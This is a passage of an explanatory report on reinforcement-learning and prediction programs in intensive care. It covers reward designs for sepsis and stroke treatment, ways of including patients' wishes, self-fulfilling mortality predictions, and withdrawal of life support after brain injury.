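A trial in Utah and Idaho, called VASSPR, should show whether starting vasopressin earlier saves lives. It compares two fixed rules and doesn't test AI. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025) describes how 13 hospitals switched every month between starting vasopressin when the dose of norepinephrine (or an equivalent drug) reached 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute and waiting until it reached 0.4. The OVISS program's median of 0.20 falls between the two. If earlier treatment saves more lives, that will support the program's advice to start earlier, but it won't show that its hourly decisions are better than a simple rule.

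The primary outcome is death from any cause within 28 days, which Peltan and colleagues call "patient-centered". It counts a patient who goes home on day ten the same as one who is on a ventilator on day 28. The other clinical outcomes in the protocol include later deaths, dialysis, and days outside the hospital, but none measures what survivors can do. The PARAMEDIC2 researchers also made survival their primary outcome, but they recorded disability.

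VASSPR has one advantage over the AI Clinician's data: it includes every adult who receives vasopressors for septic shock at the trial's hospitals, including those with limits on their treatment, and lets doctors depart from the rule to suit an individual. The results will therefore apply to the patients hospitals treat in practice. But the trial will count a death after a patient refuses more treatment the same as a death the patient wanted doctors to prevent.

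The hospitals planned to stop enrolling patients at the end of July 2025. Biotech Hunter's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial* lists about 2,050 participants and gives July 31, 2026, as the date for completing the main measurements. No results appear to have been published by early December 2026.

### Whether anyone has seen the harm

The AI Clinician has come closer to use in patient care than most programs of its kind. The first hospital study showed off-duty intensive care doctors the program's recommendations, based on batches of patient data, so the advice could not affect anyone's care. FindATrial's *AI tool for personalized sepsis treatment recommendations* lists a planned enrollment of 15. Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2* describes the second study, in which researchers planned to run the program in real time at the bedside in four London intensive care units. The registry entry,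 *AI Clinician XP2*, lists 64 planned participants and an expected finish in June 2023. It gives the study's status as "unknown" and was last updated in February 2023.

Researchers have also studied the program away from patients. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) assessed its advice against four hazards in the treatment of sepsis. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* used 24 written cases to study how its recommendations affected doctors' prescriptions. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, doctors examined six simulated patients and received both safe and unsafe advice. Such studies can show whether doctors notice a dangerous dose. They are a poor way to find out whether doctors notice advice that is medically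 reasonable but unwanted, because a mannequin has no family and no previously stated wishes about refusing treatment.

The rest of the field is at a similar stage. *From Protocols to Phenotypes*, a 2026 review, found that most AI models for intensive care were still in development or validation. *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care* (Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho, 2026) notes that most studies focus on building models rather than testing them on current patients. Another 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, advises treating most of these programs' recommendations as hypotheses to test.

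The concern that a program trained to maximize survival could prolong treatment a patient does not want is based on how such programs are designed. Nobody appears to have reported a case of this, and no published trial appears to have let such a program guide the treatment of patients with sepsis.

These programs have been tested so little on current patients that the lack of reported cases is weak evidence of safety. It would still be weak evidence if hospitals began using the programs but judged them by survival alone. To detect the harm, researchers would have to record what each patient wanted before the program gave its advice, note whether the advice changed the treatment, and ask survivors or their families afterward whether the patient would have accepted the result.

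## Experiments with other training goals

Unlike a game, medicine has no natural score. *Reward the Reward Designer*, by Basu, Romero-Soriano and Precup, argues that designing a good reward is the main obstacle to using reinforcement learning for treatment. In 2026, researchers tested rewards based on stable physiology, pain, doctors' notes and disability. All of these studies used old records, and none gave the program information about what each patient wanted.

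### Stable physiology with less treatment

*medR* describes a reward that leaves out death and instead pays the program when the patient's body becomes more stable. It starts from a health score:

Φ(s, t) = δ(t) × Σ ω × S × U

The sum runs over measurements such as heart rate and blood pressure. S is higher when the measurement is closer to normal, and ω is the measurement's importance. U is lower when the reading is old, because a normal heart rate from 12 hours ago is poor evidence of how the patient is now. The factor δ(t) shrinks as the stay goes on, to discourage the program from prolonging it. The reward for each hour is

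r = γΦ(next hour) − Φ(this hour) − λC(a)

Here C(a) is the intensity of the treatment and λ sets how heavily it is penalized. With γ at 0.99, a rise in the health score from 0.40 to 0.60 gives a reward of about 0.19, and a treatment penalty of 0.05 reduces it to 0.14.

Adding up these rewards over a stay of T hours, with the usual discounting, cancels every health score except the first and the last:

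total = γᵀΦ(end) − Φ(start) − λ × (discounted total treatment)

The program can't change the starting score, so it can raise its total only by improving the patient's final state or by treating less. If no treatment would change the final state, the lightest treatment scores highest. That could spare a dying patient a futile week on machines. But if λ is too high, the program could also deny treatment to someone who wanted it for even a small chance of benefit. The reward has no term for the patient's wishes, so the penalty for treating Helga Wanglie and Mr A would be the same if their measurements were the same.

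The researchers had a language model write several versions of the code for the reward, and they chose among them using three tests. One test measured how closely the reward tracked survival and organ failure, so survival still influenced the choice of reward even though the program was no longer rewarded for it.

They compared the result with the AI Clinician's reward of +100 for survival and −100 for death, and with older rewards for short-term physiology. The tests covered 7,501 patients with sepsis, 2,168 on ventilators and 857 on dialysis. Higher scores are better, which here means closer to zero.

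| Policy | Sepsis | Ventilation | Dialysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' actual treatment | −54.5 | −56.9 | −87.6 |
| Trained on survival (+100/−100) | −45.3 | −31.1 | −35.0 |
| Trained on an older physiology reward | −13.1 | −25.0 | −39.0 |
| Trained on medR's reward | −12.4 | −19.0 | −34.7 |

In sepsis, the older physiology reward achieved almost all of the improvement over training for survival. In dialysis, the uncertainty ranges were too wide to tell the trained policies apart.

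The larger problem is the scale. The researchers scored every policy with another reward, written by the language model DeepSeek-R1. If that reward also favors stable physiology, a program trained on stable physiology has an advantage. The gap between −12.4 and −45.3 means that one policy came closer to the language model's criteria for good care, but it doesn't show that more patients would live, or live better. The scores also come from weighted importance sampling, the method that Jeter and colleagues had criticized in the AI Clinician.

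The researchers warn of a "Pyrrhic Victory", in which a program achieves survival through aggressive treatment. This is the central worry about survival-only rewards, but the paper they cite for it is about how immune cells respond to bacterial eye infections. The researchers did find that policies trained on older rewards tended to give higher doses than medR's, which is unsurprising because medR's reward penalizes treatment. *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) also penalizes vasopressor use in its simulated sepsis patients, but it monitors blood lactate separately, so that a dangerous rise is visible even when the score is good.

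### Pain relief with and without survival

A program could instead aim at comfort. Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026), in *On Safer Reinforcement Learning Policies for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, whose two policies for pain appeared earlier as a warning against dropping survival, used this reward for each hour of a stay of T hours:

r = −w₁ × pain / (T × maximum pain) − w₂ × D

D is 1 in the final hour if the patient died by 30 days after discharge, and 0 otherwise. The weight w₂ was zero for the pain-only policy and ten times w₁ for the joint policy, so the joint policy's reward penalized a death ten times as heavily as the worst possible pain throughout the stay. Under these weights, lowering the risk of death by one percentage point justified one extra point of pain on a ten-point scale for the whole stay. Many patients would make that trade, but a patient who had chosen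 comfort care probably would not.

In these records, patients reported less pain when doctors' doses were closer to either policy. This link was stronger for the joint policy than for the one that ignored survival, and the joint policy was also the one associated with fewer deaths.

The policies differed most for patients with many other illnesses. The pain-only policy raised their opioid doses, while the joint policy limited opioids and relied more on propofol, a sedative. Opioids can suppress breathing, so the higher mortality associated with the pain-only policy could be a real effect of leaving survival out of the goal. But the pain-only policy also tended to reproduce the doses that doctors gave to the sickest patients, who were more likely to die anyway. Doctors may have given some of these patients opioids for comfort because they were already dying. Romero-Hernández and Camara call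 the effects modest and do not claim that the doses caused the deaths.

### Learning a reward from discharge summaries

Doctors' notes describe more of a patient's recovery than a database does. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* reports an attempt to turn them into a reward. A language model read discharge summaries and scored each patient's course from 1 to 5. The researchers then used 25,370 intensive care stays to train a reward that gave higher totals to stays with better scores:

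P(stay i is better than stay j) = exp(Rᵢ) / [exp(Rᵢ) + exp(Rⱼ)]

Rᵢ and Rⱼ are the total rewards for the two stays. The probability is 50% if they are equal and 73% if Rᵢ is higher by 1. Training adjusts the reward until these probabilities fit the scores.

The researchers measured how far doctors' doses were from those recommended by a policy trained on this reward. For each standard deviation increase in that difference, patients had 0.84 fewer days alive and free of ventilators, dialysis and vasopressors in the first week. This link was weaker for policies trained on other rewards. The odds of death were about 62% higher per standard deviation, almost the same as the 65% for a policy trained on survival alone. The same pattern appeared, more weakly, in the records of 4,404 patients in Amsterdam.

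Part of the result follows from how the researchers measured it. Their policy favored light treatment for less sick patients, and a day without vasopressors counts as a day free of organ support. Patients who never needed much treatment would therefore receive care that matched the policy and also score well. The researchers adjusted for how sick patients were at the start, but not for everything that happened to them later.

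The notes contain a doctor's judgment of how the stay went. The researchers added their own when they wrote the five-point scale, and the language model applied it. Three clinicians scored 150 of the summaries on the same scale and agreed with the model about as well as they agreed with one another. This is good evidence that the model reads a summary as a clinician would, but no patient had any say in the scale:

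- 1: an abrupt or early death
- 2: a prolonged or expected death
- 3: survival with a poor outcome
- 4: survival with partial recovery
- 5: survival with good recovery

The researchers instruct the model to score patients who leave for hospice or choose comfort care at 3, the same as patients newly dependent on a ventilator. Discharge to a nursing facility does not by itself lower a score to 3. Mr A's death would probably score 2. If he had survived, weak but off the ventilator, and gone to a nursing home, he could have scored 4. The reward would then be higher for the outcome he dreaded than for the death he accepted. Every survivor ranks above every patient who died, so the scale cannot represent a state worse than death. "Preference" in the paper's title refers to rankings of medical records.

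Other researchers infer the goal from what doctors do. *Estimation and Optimization of Composite Outcomes* assumes that doctors try to choose what each patient would value most, so it treats their decisions as noisy evidence of patients' preferences. SUPPORT gives reason to doubt that assumption for the decisions at issue here, since doctors knew of a patient's wish to avoid resuscitation less than half the time. A program trained on their decisions would learn their mistakes about what patients want along with their medical skill.

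### How severity can distort a reward

Rewarding lower disability seems an obvious improvement on rewarding survival. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, tested this with 44,894 stroke patients from 20 South Korean hospitals. The program chose among six combinations of drugs, mostly to prevent clots and lower cholesterol. Disability three months later ranged from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death), and the main reward was

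r = −m/6 − 0.3 (if the patient died) + 0.1 (if m is 0 or 1)

where m is the disability grade. A death scores −1.3 and a full recovery scores 0.1. With a further penalty for patients who got worse in the first three days, the program appeared to beat the doctors by 0.0101 points. Chance was a poor explanation (p = 0.0002), although the gain amounted to only 6% of one disability grade.

Rhee traced the gain to confounding, which could arise in these steps:

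1. A severe stroke leads to worse disability whatever doctors prescribe. Information from before treatment explained about 70% of the variation in the three-month grades.
2. Doctors choose drugs partly according to how severe the stroke is.
3. The program therefore sees low rewards after the drugs that sicker patients received, even if those drugs did no harm.
4. Unless it separates severity from the effect of the drugs, it learns to prefer what healthier patients received.
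5. The evaluation uses the same reward and the same kind of records, so it can repeat the mistake and report an improvement.

Suppose, with invented figures, that patients average a grade of 1 after a mild stroke and 4 after a severe one, and that two drugs have no effect at all. If 80% of the patients on drug A had mild strokes and 80% of those on drug B had severe ones, the average grades are 1.6 for drug A and 3.4 for drug B, so drug A looks far better even though neither works.

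To remove this effect, Rhee trained a separate model to predict each patient's grade from information recorded before treatment. The new reward counted only the difference between the actual and the predicted grade:

r = −(m − predicted m)/6

In the example, both drugs now score zero on average. Rhee adjusted the penalty for early worsening in the same way.

| Reward | Apparent gain over doctors | 95% confidence interval |
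|---|---|---|
| Disability at three months | +0.0069 | 0.0001 to 0.014 |
| The same, with a penalty for early worsening | +0.0101 | 0.006 to 0.014 |
| Both parts adjusted for severity | +0.0025 | −0.002 to 0.007 |
| Disability at one year | +0.0133 | 0.006 to 0.020 |
| Disability at one year, adjusted for severity | −0.0004 | −0.005 to 0.004 |

After full adjustment, the three-month gain was small enough that it could be due to chance (p = 0.291). In an exact calculation, the adjustment should not change the gap between the program's value and the doctors', because the predicted grade is fixed before treatment and subtracting it lowers both values by the same amount. The change in the gap suggests that the original evaluation had not fully separated the severity of the patients' illness from the effects of their drugs.

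The three-month comparison is flawed because the adjusted reward also dropped the extra points for death and near-complete recovery, which may account for some of the change. The one-year result is stronger evidence, because the one-year rewards never included those points and the gain disappeared there too. Adjustment can also remove part of a real benefit, which Rhee estimated could be up to 27%. Even allowing for that, the gain would be less than 3% of a disability grade.

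A common test for hidden confounding had missed the problem. The test measures how strongly an unmeasured factor would have to affect both treatment and outcome to explain a result, and the apparent gain of 0.0101 passed easily. But the factor distorting this result was stroke severity, which the researchers had measured, and it did so through the reward. The program's own estimates of its value were worse still, at 5 to 131 times those from the separate evaluation method used for the table.

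Rhee tried 14 rewards and five families of algorithms, though not in every combination. The hospitals already followed treatment guidelines closely, which left little room for improvement, and the program made only two decisions per patient. A functional reward might do better elsewhere. But severity predicts death as well as disability, so the same error could inflate the results of programs trained on survival. Choosing a goal closer to what patients want does not make it easier to tell from old records which treatment achieves it.

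### Giving each patient personal weights

Even a reward free of confounding would apply the same values to everyone. Researchers could account for a patient's wishes by changing the reward for that patient, removing treatments the patient refuses, or forecasting several outcomes and letting the patient weigh them.

Butler, Laber and colleagues (2018), in *Incorporating Patient Preferences into Estimation of Optimal Individualized Treatment Rules*, changed the reward. They combined two outcomes, Y and Z, into one score:

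U = wY + (1 − w)Z

The weight w lies between 0 and 1 and differs from patient to patient. Someone with a weight of 0.8 cares four times as much about Y as about Z. In a lecture on the method, Kosorok, Freeman and Leete (2021), in *Precision Medicine*, explain that patients can't be expected to pick such a number without special training. Butler and colleagues therefore estimated it from yes-or-no questions. They assumed that each patient has a hidden preference h, and that the probability of answering yes to question j is

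P(yes) = 1 / [1 + exp(−aⱼ − bⱼh)]

where aⱼ and bⱼ describe the question. The computer finds the h that best fits a patient's answers and converts it into a weight.

They tried this on a trial of schizophrenia drugs, using nine questions about patients' attitudes to medication. A rule based only on symptom relief tended to favor newer drugs, and one based only on side effects tended to favor an older drug, perphenazine. The weighted rule fell between the two.

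Preferences can also change during treatment. *Using Patient Preferences to Estimate Optimal Treatment Strategies for Competing Outcomes* (2016), a doctoral dissertation, let patients' satisfaction with earlier results affect their estimated weights. In *Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning*, Zhong and Wang (2026) repeat the questionnaire at each stage and allow more than two treatments, but they have tested the method only on simulated patients. Asking patients to compare whole courses of treatment would be more direct, but each patient in a trial goes through only one, as *Latent Utility Q-Learning for Preference-Adaptive Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2023) points out.

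The formula fails for someone like Mr A. Let Y be survival and Z be going home, each scored 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Death then scores 0, and survival in a nursing home scores w. Because w can't be negative, the formula never ranks the nursing home below death, however the patient answers the questions.

Butler and colleagues proved that their formula can reproduce the best choices of any patient who always prefers a treatment that is better on both outcomes. Mr A could fail to meet this condition, even though it sounds minimal. Suppose treatment A gives him a 30% chance of survival, including an 11% chance of going home, and treatment B gives him 25% and 10%. If he values going home at 1, death at 0 and a nursing home at −0.5, treatment A scores 0.11 − 0.5 × 0.19 = 0.015, and treatment B scores 0.10 − 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.025. He should choose treatment B, even though treatment A is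 better on both outcomes, because most of the extra chance of survival with treatment A is a chance of living in a nursing home.

The remedy is to give each outcome its own value for each patient, as in the scoring of RESCUEicp with negative weights:

Qᵢ(s, a) = Σ P(k | s, a) × vᵢ(k)

P is the probability of outcome k after treatment a, and vᵢ(k) is the value of that outcome to patient i, which may be negative. Estimating these values requires more answers from patients, who are often too ill to give any. *Estimating optimal individualized treatment rules with multistate processes* describes a shortcut in which clinicians or a patient survey supply a set of possible weights, and each new patient gets the treatment rule for the weights closest to their own. A patient with unusual values, as Helga Wanglie's may have been, could get a rule based on values quite different from theirs.

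Personal weights also allow any preference to be outweighed. If a patient refuses a tracheostomy, a program can only give the procedure a low value, and a large enough gain elsewhere in the sum will override the refusal.

### Removing treatments the patient refuses

A refusal can instead act as a limit on the program. Let Aᵢ(s) be the treatments that patient i would accept in state s. The program chooses the treatment in Aᵢ(s) with the highest value, where

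Qᵢ(s, a) = E[r + γ × max Qᵢ(s′, a′)]

and the maximum covers only treatments a′ that the patient would accept in the next state, s′. Rhee used a similar filter to keep recommendations within clinical guidelines, and it caught violations at a rate of 6%.

A patient's restrictions on later treatments can change which treatment is best now. Suppose a patient accepts a ventilator but refuses a tracheostomy. A program that only deletes the tracheostomy from today's options may still recommend the ventilator because past patients did well on it, even though many of them did well only after the tracheostomy that this patient refuses. To calculate the right values, researchers need records of patients treated within similar limits, but studies such as ARISE FLUIDS excluded these patients.

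A filter follows clear refusals better than conditional ones, such as accepting a ventilator for a week but not for life. The allowed treatments can change with time and the patient's condition, but only if somebody has asked the patient about those circumstances. An outdated refusal would also rule out a treatment the patient now wants, however much it might help.

The filter leaves the program's goal unchanged. If the reward is survival alone, the program will use every remaining treatment to prolong life, including some the patient never thought to refuse. If the only available actions are doses of fluid and vasopressor, removing some of them won't lead the program to recommend comfort care.

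### Forecasting survival and function separately

A program can also avoid combining the outcomes. For each treatment, it would report two forecasts:

Q(s, a) = [P(survival | s, a), P(going home | s, a)]

The patient or surrogate then decides what matters more. The invented figures below show why the choice can differ between patients.

| Option | Death | Survival in a nursing home | Return home |
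|---|---|---|---|
| More aggressive treatment | 60% | 28% | 12% |
| Less aggressive treatment | 70% | 12% | 18% |
| Comfort care only | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Let v be the value of surviving in a nursing home, with death at 0 and going home at 1. More aggressive treatment is best if v is above 0.375, less aggressive treatment if v is between −1.5 and 0.375, and comfort care if v is below −1.5. To use this, a patient only needs to recognize which range sounds right, not name an exact value.

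In *Linear Fitted-Q Iteration with Multiple Reward Functions*, Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy (2012) developed a method that calculates the best treatment for every possible weighting at once. It also identifies treatments that are not best under any weighting, which doctors could leave out of the discussion. They used the method to design a decision aid for schizophrenia that covers symptoms, weight gain and quality of life. *Set-valued dynamic treatment regimes* (2012) describes a related method that can recommend several treatments instead of forcing a choice between competing outcomes.

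Forecasts are harder to interpret when treatment involves a series of decisions, because the chance of survival after today's treatment depends on what doctors do tomorrow. If the survival forecast assumes that they will keep maximizing survival, and the forecast of going home assumes that they will keep maximizing function, no single plan can achieve both. A hospital would have this problem if it simply displayed the outputs of two separately trained programs. Lizotte and colleagues avoid it by working out the later decisions separately for each weighting.

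The forecasts also need data on function, which hospitals record less reliably than death, and the confounding that Rhee found can distort both forecasts. No family could weigh new figures every four hours, so this approach suits large decisions, such as whether to perform a tracheostomy, better than dose adjustments. A hospital could combine it with a filter for firm refusals and let a program advise on doses only within the plan the patient had chosen.

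Someone would still have to act on the forecasts, and in SUPPORT, giving doctors similar information did little to change their patients' care.

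## Predictions of death used in hospitals

Programs that recommend treatment are barely used with patients yet, but some hospitals already use programs that predict death. *Machine Learning in Palliative Care*, a 2026 review, found that predicting death and survival was the most studied use of machine learning in that field. Hospitals mostly use these predictions to prompt a conversation about a patient's goals while the patient can still take part. The same prediction could also lead doctors to stop treating someone who would have recovered.

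### Reminding cancer doctors to talk with patients

Cancer doctors correctly identify fewer than half of the patients who will die within 6 to 12 months, and most patients with cancer die without a recorded discussion of their goals. To change this, Manz, Parikh and colleagues tested a system of reminders at nine University of Pennsylvania cancer clinics (*Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians*, 2020).

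Every Thursday, an algorithm used health records to estimate the 180-day risk of death for each patient with an appointment the following week. Clinicians received an email comparing how many "serious illness conversations" they and their colleagues had held. These are structured discussions of what patients understand about their illness and what matters most to them. The email linked to a list of up to six patients with the highest risks, all at least 10%. On the morning of each listed patient's appointment, the clinician also got a text message suggesting a conversation, unless they had opted out.

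The clinics started using the system at different times, in random order, so the researchers could compare clinics that had it with those still waiting. Among 14,607 patients, the share of high-risk appointments that led to a recorded conversation rose from 3.6% to 15.2%. Manz, Zhang and colleagues (2023) then reported 40-week results, covering 20,506 patients, in *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations*.

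| Outcome | Without reminders | With reminders |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation at a high-risk appointment | 3.4% | 13.5% |
| Conversation at any other appointment | 0.9% | 3.0% |
| **Among patients who died** | | |
| Had a conversation | 19.5% | 31.4% |
| Cancer drugs in the last 14 days of life | 10.4% | 7.5% |
| Intensive care in the last 30 days of life | 16.9% | 15.7% |
| Died in the hospital | 11.7% | 11.9% |
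| Enrolled in hospice | 59.6% | 60.6% |

The reminders clearly led to more conversations, but the evidence that they changed treatment is weaker. After adjusting for clinic and time period, the researchers estimated that the odds of receiving cancer drugs near death fell by three-quarters (odds ratio 0.25, 0.11 to 0.57). The unadjusted ratio is about 0.70 (roughly 0.43 to 1.14), so the result depends heavily on the adjustment. A trial with staggered starts needs such an adjustment, but only 24 patients in the comparison group had received the drugs. Among the patients the algorithm had flagged, the rate fell only from 8.3% to 7.2%, which chance could explain.

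The researchers describe cancer drugs in the last two weeks of life as low-value care, and many patients would agree. But the trial did not measure quality of life or record who wanted the drugs, so it can't show how much of the reduction was in unwanted treatment.

It is also unclear how much the predictions contributed. Conversations roughly tripled among patients the algorithm had not flagged, perhaps because the emails and messages had changed doctors' habits. *Behavioral economic implementation strategies to improve serious illness communication* is the protocol for a follow-up trial that would compare messages to clinicians, messages to patients, both and neither, among about 5,500 high-risk patients. In the 2024 results, neither kind of message clearly increased conversations on its own, and the combination had only a modest effect.

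Automatic referral seems to do more than a reminder. Ravi Parikh and colleagues tested it in *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer* (2025). An algorithm picked out patients with advanced cancer, and the clinic referred them to palliative care unless their oncologist objected. Many more patients saw a palliative care specialist and fewer received cancer drugs near death, but their quality of life did not measurably improve.

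These results are somewhat better than those of SUPPORT, in which forecasts and a specially trained nurse changed almost nothing. The Pennsylvania reminders arrived on the morning of the appointment and were for one specific action. Even so, patients' use of intensive care and hospice hardly changed.

By the end of the 40 weeks, 35.2% of the high-risk patients had died, compared with 3.4% of the others. Almost two-thirds of the patients on the doctors' lists were still alive. Listing patients who survive does little harm when the list only prompts a conversation, since a patient who lives for years may still be glad to have had it, but it would do great harm if doctors treated the list as a reason to stop treatment.

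### How a prediction can make itself come true

In a hypothetical example, a mortality predictor flags 100 intensive care patients as likely to die, 20 of whom would survive with full treatment. Doctors can't tell which 20, and they withdraw treatment from 80 of the 100. All 80 die, including 16 who would have survived. Of the 20 patients whose treatment continues, four survive. The recorded death rate among flagged patients is therefore 96%, when it would have been 80% if all had received full treatment.

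If s is the share who would survive with treatment and w is the share whose treatment doctors withdraw, then

survival in the records = s(1 − w)

Suppose 20% of patients would survive with continued treatment, but doctors withdraw it from 80 of every 100, and those 80 die. Of the 20 still treated, four survive. A program retrained on these records will give similar patients a 4% chance of survival instead of 20%. If doctors again withdraw treatment from 80 of the next 100, four will survive and the new prediction will look perfectly accurate. If the lower figure persuades them to withdraw treatment from 95, only one will survive, and the next version will predict an even lower chance of survival.

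The other 64 patients who died after withdrawal would have died anyway. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine*, a philosophical analysis, calls a prediction "transformative" if acting on it changes the outcome and "operative" if acting on it changes only how the outcome comes about. The records look the same in both cases, so doctors can't learn from the 64 correct predictions how to avoid the 16 mistakes.

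*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how a fixed cut-off could produce this result. In its hypothetical example, a hospital offers a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A program gives a patient with failing lungs and a past stem-cell transplant a 9% chance, so the patient does not get the machine and dies. After several years of such decisions, the retrained program puts the chance for similar patients at 0%. By then the machines may have improved enough to save them, but the hospital cannot find out because it has no new cases.

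### Accurate predictions that harm patients

Hospitals often test whether a program's predictions remain accurate once doctors are using it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that a program can pass this test even when its use is causing deaths.

In the paper's main example, a hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. It uses a program that predicts survival from how fast the tumor is growing, and treats only those predicted to live longest, whose tumors grow slowly. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the patients who benefit most.

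Invented figures show why the program seems to improve. Suppose the hospital has 100 patients with each type of tumor. When everyone received radiotherapy, 60 patients with slow-growing tumors and 40 with fast-growing tumors were alive after six months. Under the new rule, 60 patients with slow-growing tumors are still alive after six months, but only 20 with fast-growing tumors are.

The AUC, a common measure of accuracy, is the probability that the program gives a randomly chosen survivor a better score than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In this example, 20 more deaths widened the difference between the two groups, which raised the AUC from 0.60 to 0.71.

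Another common check is calibration, which means that, for example, 40% of the patients given a 40% chance of survival do survive. This check would reveal a change, since only 20% of the patients with fast-growing tumors now survive. But if a hospital responded by correcting the prediction to 20%, the prediction would be accurate and the harm would continue. van Amsterdam and colleagues also proved that if a program is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, it has not changed any outcomes. Either doctors treat patients as they did before, or they have changed only treatments that make no difference.

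A program's measured accuracy can also fall because doctors use its warnings to prevent harm. If a program warns that a patient's blood pressure will drop and doctors prevent the drop, the warning looks like a false alarm. Balcarcel and colleagues worry that hospitals will abandon useful programs because of these apparent errors.

The proofs cover a simple case in which the program uses one yes-or-no fact about each patient, doctors follow a fixed cut-off, and they treated either everyone or no one before the program was introduced. Real hospitals are more complicated, so the results show what can happen but not how often. The researchers recommend randomly assigning some caregivers to use the program and comparing patient outcomes. The Pennsylvania trials randomized clinics in this way but did not report overall survival.

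### Withdrawal after cardiac arrest and brain injury

Doctors' own predictions can be self-fulfilling, and the best evidence comes from patients in a coma. As many as 70% of deaths after acute brain injury follow a decision to withhold or withdraw life-sustaining treatment, according to *Burying our mistakes*. After such a decision, the patient is very unlikely to survive and prove the prediction wrong. *Implementation of locally processed neuron-specific enolase is associated with improved guideline-concordant neuroprognostication* describes one hospital's records of 69 cardiac arrest patients whose doctors withdrew treatment because of a poor neurological prognosis. Of these patients, 68 died in the hospital and the other was transferred.

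Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, tried to estimate what would have happened if treatment had continued. They studied 2,391 patients who were unresponsive after cardiac arrest at a hospital in Pittsburgh. Of these, 1,431 died after doctors withdrew treatment, or died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest when doctors might have limited their treatment. Three or four experts from a panel of 38 reviewed each death, and each expert separately estimated the patient's chance of waking up and leaving the hospital alive if treatment had continued.

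At least one expert put the chance of recovery at 1% or more in 63.8% of the 1,431 cases. All the experts did so in 15.9% of cases, and all put it below 1% in 36.2%. The 63.8% figure is high partly because a single estimate of 1% was enough for a case to count. With a threshold of 10%, at least one expert saw potential for recovery in 14.2% of cases, and all of them did in only 18 cases. The typical estimate was below 1%.

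These estimates may be too low, because the experts had also trained in hospitals where doctors withdraw treatment. They knew that the patients had died, and experts from the treating hospital were more pessimistic than outsiders. The timing of withdrawal is also a concern. When doctors withdrew treatment because of a poor neurological prognosis, half of the withdrawals came within 76 hours of the cardiac arrest and a quarter came within 37 hours. A quarter of the patients who recovered consciousness and went home or to further care took more than 91 hours to wake.

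Researchers have compared patients with severe brain injuries whose doctors withdrew life-sustaining treatment with similar patients whose treatment continued. *Recovery Potential in Patients Who Died After Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Treatment* (Sanders et al., 2024) used information such as age and injury severity to calculate each patient's probability of withdrawal. The data came from 1,392 patients at 18 American trauma centers, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking life-support decisions* (2024).

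Doctors had withdrawn treatment from 90 patients, more than 30% of them within three days of the injury. The researchers matched 80 of them to patients with a similar probability of withdrawal whose treatment had continued. Of the 56 patients with continued treatment whom they could follow for six months, 31 died. More than 30% of the survivors, or about one in seven of the 56, regained at least partial independence. The two groups may still have differed in ways the records did not capture, such as a doctor's impression at the bedside, so the patients whose treatment was withdrawn might have done worse than their matches even if it had continued.

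A study of more than 500 patients, which UPMC (2026) announced in January, gave a higher estimate. It suggested that more than one in three critically ill patients with severe brain injury could have become partly independent if their treatment had continued. Longer follow-up may explain some of the difference. NR Times' *Early care withdrawal may limit recovery after severe TBI, study suggests* (2026) reports that more than a third of patients who were fully dependent at three months could spend at least eight hours a day on their own by 24 months.

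The Neurocritical Care Society recommends delaying decisions about withdrawing life-sustaining treatment for at least 72 hours after a severe brain injury, according to *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments*. When the prognosis after a cardiac arrest remains unclear, *Guidelines for Neuroprognostication in Comatose Adult Survivors of Cardiac Arrest* recommends longer observation if this fits the patient's goals. Doctors do not always follow such advice. In one group of patients, described in *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients*, doctors limited treatment early for about a third of those with an unclear prognosis.

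Withdrawing life support can be reasonable even when the patient has a chance of recovery. Elmer and colleagues counted being conscious but dependent on others as a good outcome, partly because many such patients continue to improve. Some patients would rather die than live that way, and a surrogate who knows this may reasonably refuse further treatment. But the surrogate needs an honest estimate of the patient's chance of recovery to make that decision.

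These studies show the kind of data a mortality predictor would learn from. If a program treats every death after withdrawal as proof that the patient could not have survived, it will repeat the pessimism of the doctors in its training data. None of the studies tested an AI, and they do not show that a mortality predictor has caused a death of this kind.

### Using AI to settle disputes about futility

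Prince and colleagues argue that AI could help families and doctors who disagree about whether treatment is futile. Software could list the facts and goals the two sides agree and disagree on, and correct mistakes about the prognosis. A predictor could give a more precise estimate of what treatment would achieve. Other programs could estimate the cost of treatment, or compare a family's view with a survey of what local people consider reasonable.

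An independent estimate of survival would help most when doctors and families disagree about facts. A doctor may overstate how hopeless a prognosis is, or a family may expect a recovery that no similar patient has made, and the estimate could bring them closer to agreement. It would have done little for Helga Wanglie's husband and her doctors, who disagreed about whether life in permanent unconsciousness was worth prolonging.

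Prince and colleagues set several conditions for using an AI. It must be at least as accurate as the people who now make the prediction, and researchers must test it on local patients, since most medical AI is trained on American records. If patients would rather have a relative decide, that may be a reason not to use the program even if it is more accurate. Its output should inform the discussion without settling it, and doctors or courts should remain responsible for the decision.

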